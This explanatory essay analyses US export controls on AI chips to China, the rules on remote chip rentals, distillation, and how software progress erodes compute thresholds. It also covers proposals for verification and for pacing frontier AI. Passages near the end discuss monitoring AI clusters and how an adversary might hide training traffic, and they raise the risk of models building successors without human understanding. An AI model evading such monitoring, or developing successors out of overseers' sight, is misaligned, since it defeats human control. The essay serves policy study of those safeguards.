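The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said it was targeting chips "critical for military advantage". In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

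President Trump then partly reopened the Chinese market. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including independent testing, a 25% tariff and a cap at half the quantity shipped to American customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. The administration never approved sales of the generation in between, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

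This time Beijing restricted H200 imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At the speed DeepSeek's chips achieved when training V3, 10,000 H200s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 100-day training run, and 600,000 could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why.

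Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

A new rule aimed at this route took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they may lose access to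 future chips. (Ordinary recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.)

A "significant" amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 750 of them. DeepSeek's final V3 run took 2.788 million hours on chips of similar speed, which 750 chips would complete in

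2,788,000 / 750 ≈ 3,700 hours,

or about five months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them almost 13 years. The limit therefore still allows a Chinese developer to rent enough chips to repeat what DeepSeek did in 2024, but far too few for the largest current runs.

The rule may face a legal challenge. The bureau claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised companies that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate the practice.

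### Have the controls preserved the American lead?

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, expects the November rule to "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The earlier controls did not stop Chinese developers from following about seven months behind.

The controls had large gaps for most of that time. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and that the 2023 rules banned. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips for V3, so even the low figure would be enough for several such projects.

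Chinese developers probably got more computing power by renting chips than through licensed sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about $11–15 billion a quarter, compared with $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in Nvidia's latest quarter. The comparison is rough because some of the affected chips would have served customers outside China. Nvidia says it has enough other orders to make up for the loss. If so, many of the chips withheld from Chinese developers will go to other buyers, including American developers.

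Chinese developers say they lack compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. He had an interest in getting the embargo lifted, but DeepSeek's late-2025 technical report on its V3.2 model is harder to dismiss as lobbying. It admits that the model has less general knowledge than the leading closed models and attributes this to less training compute. The IFP estimate that top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones also suggests a real shortage.

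But American policy explains only part of the shortage. The Chinese government evidently preferred to develop a domestic chip industry while 600,000 chips waited in Hong Kong, even though its AI companies wanted more compute immediately. Nobody can observe how close Chinese models would be without the American controls, so the seven-month lag could mean that the controls achieved little or that they stopped China from catching up.

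### Restricting distillation and protecting weights

A country without enough chips can still benefit from its rival's chips by training on the outputs of the rival's models, which is called distillation, or by stealing the models. AI companies try to prevent distillation by hiding their models' reasoning, checking customers' identities and closing suspicious accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms in China or other countries where it does not offer its products.

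A few leaks could defeat these measures. If Anthropic's new defences block 90% of harvesting, the low end of its estimate, a campaign as large as MiniMax's could still collect about 10 billion tokens, more than twice what is enough to distil R1. If they block 99%, the high end, it could collect only 1 billion. The companies also can't block every output without losing their customers, and anything a customer publishes may end up in someone else's training data.

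Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on the weights of some advanced models. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so little changes in practice, and companies' own security remains the main protection for weights. Companies have many copies to protect, because training a model normally requires keeping copies of its weights on different chips and saving more along the way. Barnett also warns that nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy of a dangerous model is gone.

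Even perfect security would gain only limited time, because open-weight models have usually matched the best closed ones within months. Those months can still be valuable. In late 2026 American security agencies urged organisations to replace their encryption sooner, partly because of discoveries by AI developers. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that such surprises would be more dangerous if closed American models lacked a large lead, since attackers might then have the same abilities before anyone fixed the weaknesses.

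### How better software erodes a limit

Suppose a dangerous capability now requires a training run of C₀ FLOP, and software progress reduces the requirement by a factor of s each year. After t years, the capability needs

C = C₀ / sᵗ

If C₀ is 10²⁶, the size of the largest runs of 2025, the requirement falls as follows:

| Yearly software progress | FLOP needed after three years | Years until 750 H100s could do the training in 100 days |
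|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.9 |

These rates cover the range of estimates that Barnett cites. The data behind the highest rate include many small models trained by distillation, so it probably overstates how quickly a developer could catch up without a stronger model to learn from. Even at the lowest rate, within less than four years a legally rented cluster would be enough to reach the capability.

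Barnett expects compute limits to eventually become useless if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough. A card that can do about 10¹⁴ useful operations a second can do almost 10²¹ in 100 days. Software progress would reduce the requirement from 10²⁶ operations to that level in about ten and a half years at 3-fold a year, or about five years at 10-fold. Chip controls can therefore delay others from reaching a fixed level of capability, but can't permanently prevent it.

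The delay from the control also depends on how fast software improves. Suppose a country can already manage 10²⁵ FLOP and would double its training compute every year if it could buy chips freely. With 3-fold software progress a year, it would reach the 10²⁶ capability in about 15 months. If the control kept its compute constant, it would need about 25 months, a delay of ten months. With 10-fold software progress a year, it would need about 9 months without the control and 12 with it, a delay of only three months.

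A lead at the frontier is less vulnerable to this erosion because better methods help both sides. If everyone adopts the same improvement, a developer with 16 times as much compute keeps that advantage. But the lead is shorter in time when software improves faster. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 16-fold advantage equals a lead of about 13 months when software improves 2.7-fold a year, but only about 8.5 months when it improves 10-fold.

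### When a chip shortage also slows the software

These calculations assume that a developer with few chips gets the full benefit of better software, but it won't if many improvements work best in large training runs. Forethought suggested that software progress might have been half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. A 3-fold yearly gain would then be √3, or about 1.7-fold. The compute requirement would fall from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three years, rather than to 4 × 10²⁴, and the 750 rented chips would be enough after seven years instead of three and a half.

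The gains were smaller still in very small runs. Gundlach and colleagues combined their own experiments with estimates from other papers and concluded that the efficiency of methods at that scale improved less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of at most about 1.5 a year. They studied pretraining in models far smaller than any a government would restrict, so their figure is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

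A chip shortage also makes it harder to discover better methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI systems take over research, a country with equally efficient models but a sixteenth of its rival's chips could run only a sixteenth as many AI researchers.

A follower can often adopt a method that someone else discovered, or train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chip controls therefore probably do more to slow a rival trying to lead than one content to reproduce an older capability. That makes them better suited to keeping a lead than to stopping the spread of a particular dangerous capability.

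### What an agreement to slow down would need

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett considers a different use of compute limits, which countries would apply to themselves as well as their rivals. They would ban training runs above a set threshold, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermines the threshold and let other countries check their compliance. People could keep using existing models that are not dangerous.

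The research restrictions are meant to counter erosion, and Barnett thinks governments would need some of them to restrain AI for more than a few months. Without them, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring ever smaller clusters. Developers might also learn to split one large run among many clusters too small to be monitored. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a capable adversary might hide that traffic.

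Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Much of his concern is that a model trained on 100,000 chips may run on only a few, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch small clusters as well as giant data centres. Because nobody knows in advance which step will be irreversible, he recommends preparing now with chips that report their location, monitoring methods that can distinguish training from ordinary use, and inspectors who work permanently inside AI companies.

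Some of these measures conflict with the current American controls. Barnett would rather small buyers rent computing power than own chips, because rented chips stay in large data centres where officials can monitor them. The November rule stops data centres from renting many advanced chips to Chinese companies without a licence. The rule makes sense for protecting a lead, but it gives China another reason to make its own chips. If China succeeds, the supply will be less concentrated and an agreement will be harder to verify. Barnett would prefer to keep the supply concentrated by restricting exports of the machines that make chips.

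An agreement would also require more trust than export controls do. China and the United States might both have to let foreigners inspect their military data centres. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as evidence that hostile powers can accept intrusive inspections, but missiles are much easier to count than copies of a file.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

Several AI companies began calling for slower development in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the first part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and the second on 30 November. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, he still considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable. He wants the law to require independent audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and risk assessments even for models that companies use only internally. Under his proposal, a public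 authority could stop the training or release of a model above certain levels of capability if the company lacked adequate safeguards, even if nobody had identified an immediate danger.

Amodei also proposes an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop AI further. The wait is meant to prevent a chain of models that build their successors without human understanding. A fixed delay slows progress by a larger proportion when progress is faster. If a new generation normally takes six months, a 90-day wait makes it nine, which slows progress by a third. If automated research cut the six months to one, the same wait would make it four, which would slow progress by three quarters.

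OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a separate proposal on the same day. They want companies to keep competing, but under common standards that require each company to show it has the right safeguards before crossing the next capability threshold. They suggest that the measurement include perplexity, the pretraining score that OpenAI had just published for its own models.

Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on capability would still apply if a developer reached the same score with a tenth of the compute. But perplexity would be a poor measure of capability on its own, because it misses the gains from reasoning and post-training. Companies could also choose test texts on which their models score well, so regulators would need a common test that nobody had trained on.

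Fist, Khan and colleagues would link the threshold to automated AI research instead. The government would give any company that crossed the threshold incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing models. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, and worry that a badly designed regulator could concentrate power in a few companies.

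David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, accuses Anthropic of trying to capture the regulator. He says a draft law circulated by the company's lobbyists would apply to models trained with a hundredth of the compute of today's best, so small developers would have to pay for audits that only large ones can afford. A threshold that low does have a purpose, because better software reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If that requirement falls 3-fold a year, a developer could match today's best models with a hundredth of the compute in about four years, or in two years if it falls 10-fold a year.

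Regulators who use a compute threshold therefore have to choose between lowering it as software improves, to keep covering a fixed capability, and raising it as training runs grow, to keep covering only a few leading developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 (range 61 to 528) by the start of 2030, up from one in February 2025.

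Slowing AI development at home could also use up the American lead. If American developers slowed by a third and Chinese developers did not, a seven-month lead would disappear in 21 months. It might last longer, because Chinese developers who rely on copying would have less to copy. Amodei therefore wants to combine domestic rules with strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a ban on remote access and better protection of model weights. Together these should extend the lead and give American companies time to be careful. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sees an agreement with China as the only workable path, since a system that nobody can control threatens its creators as much as their rivals.
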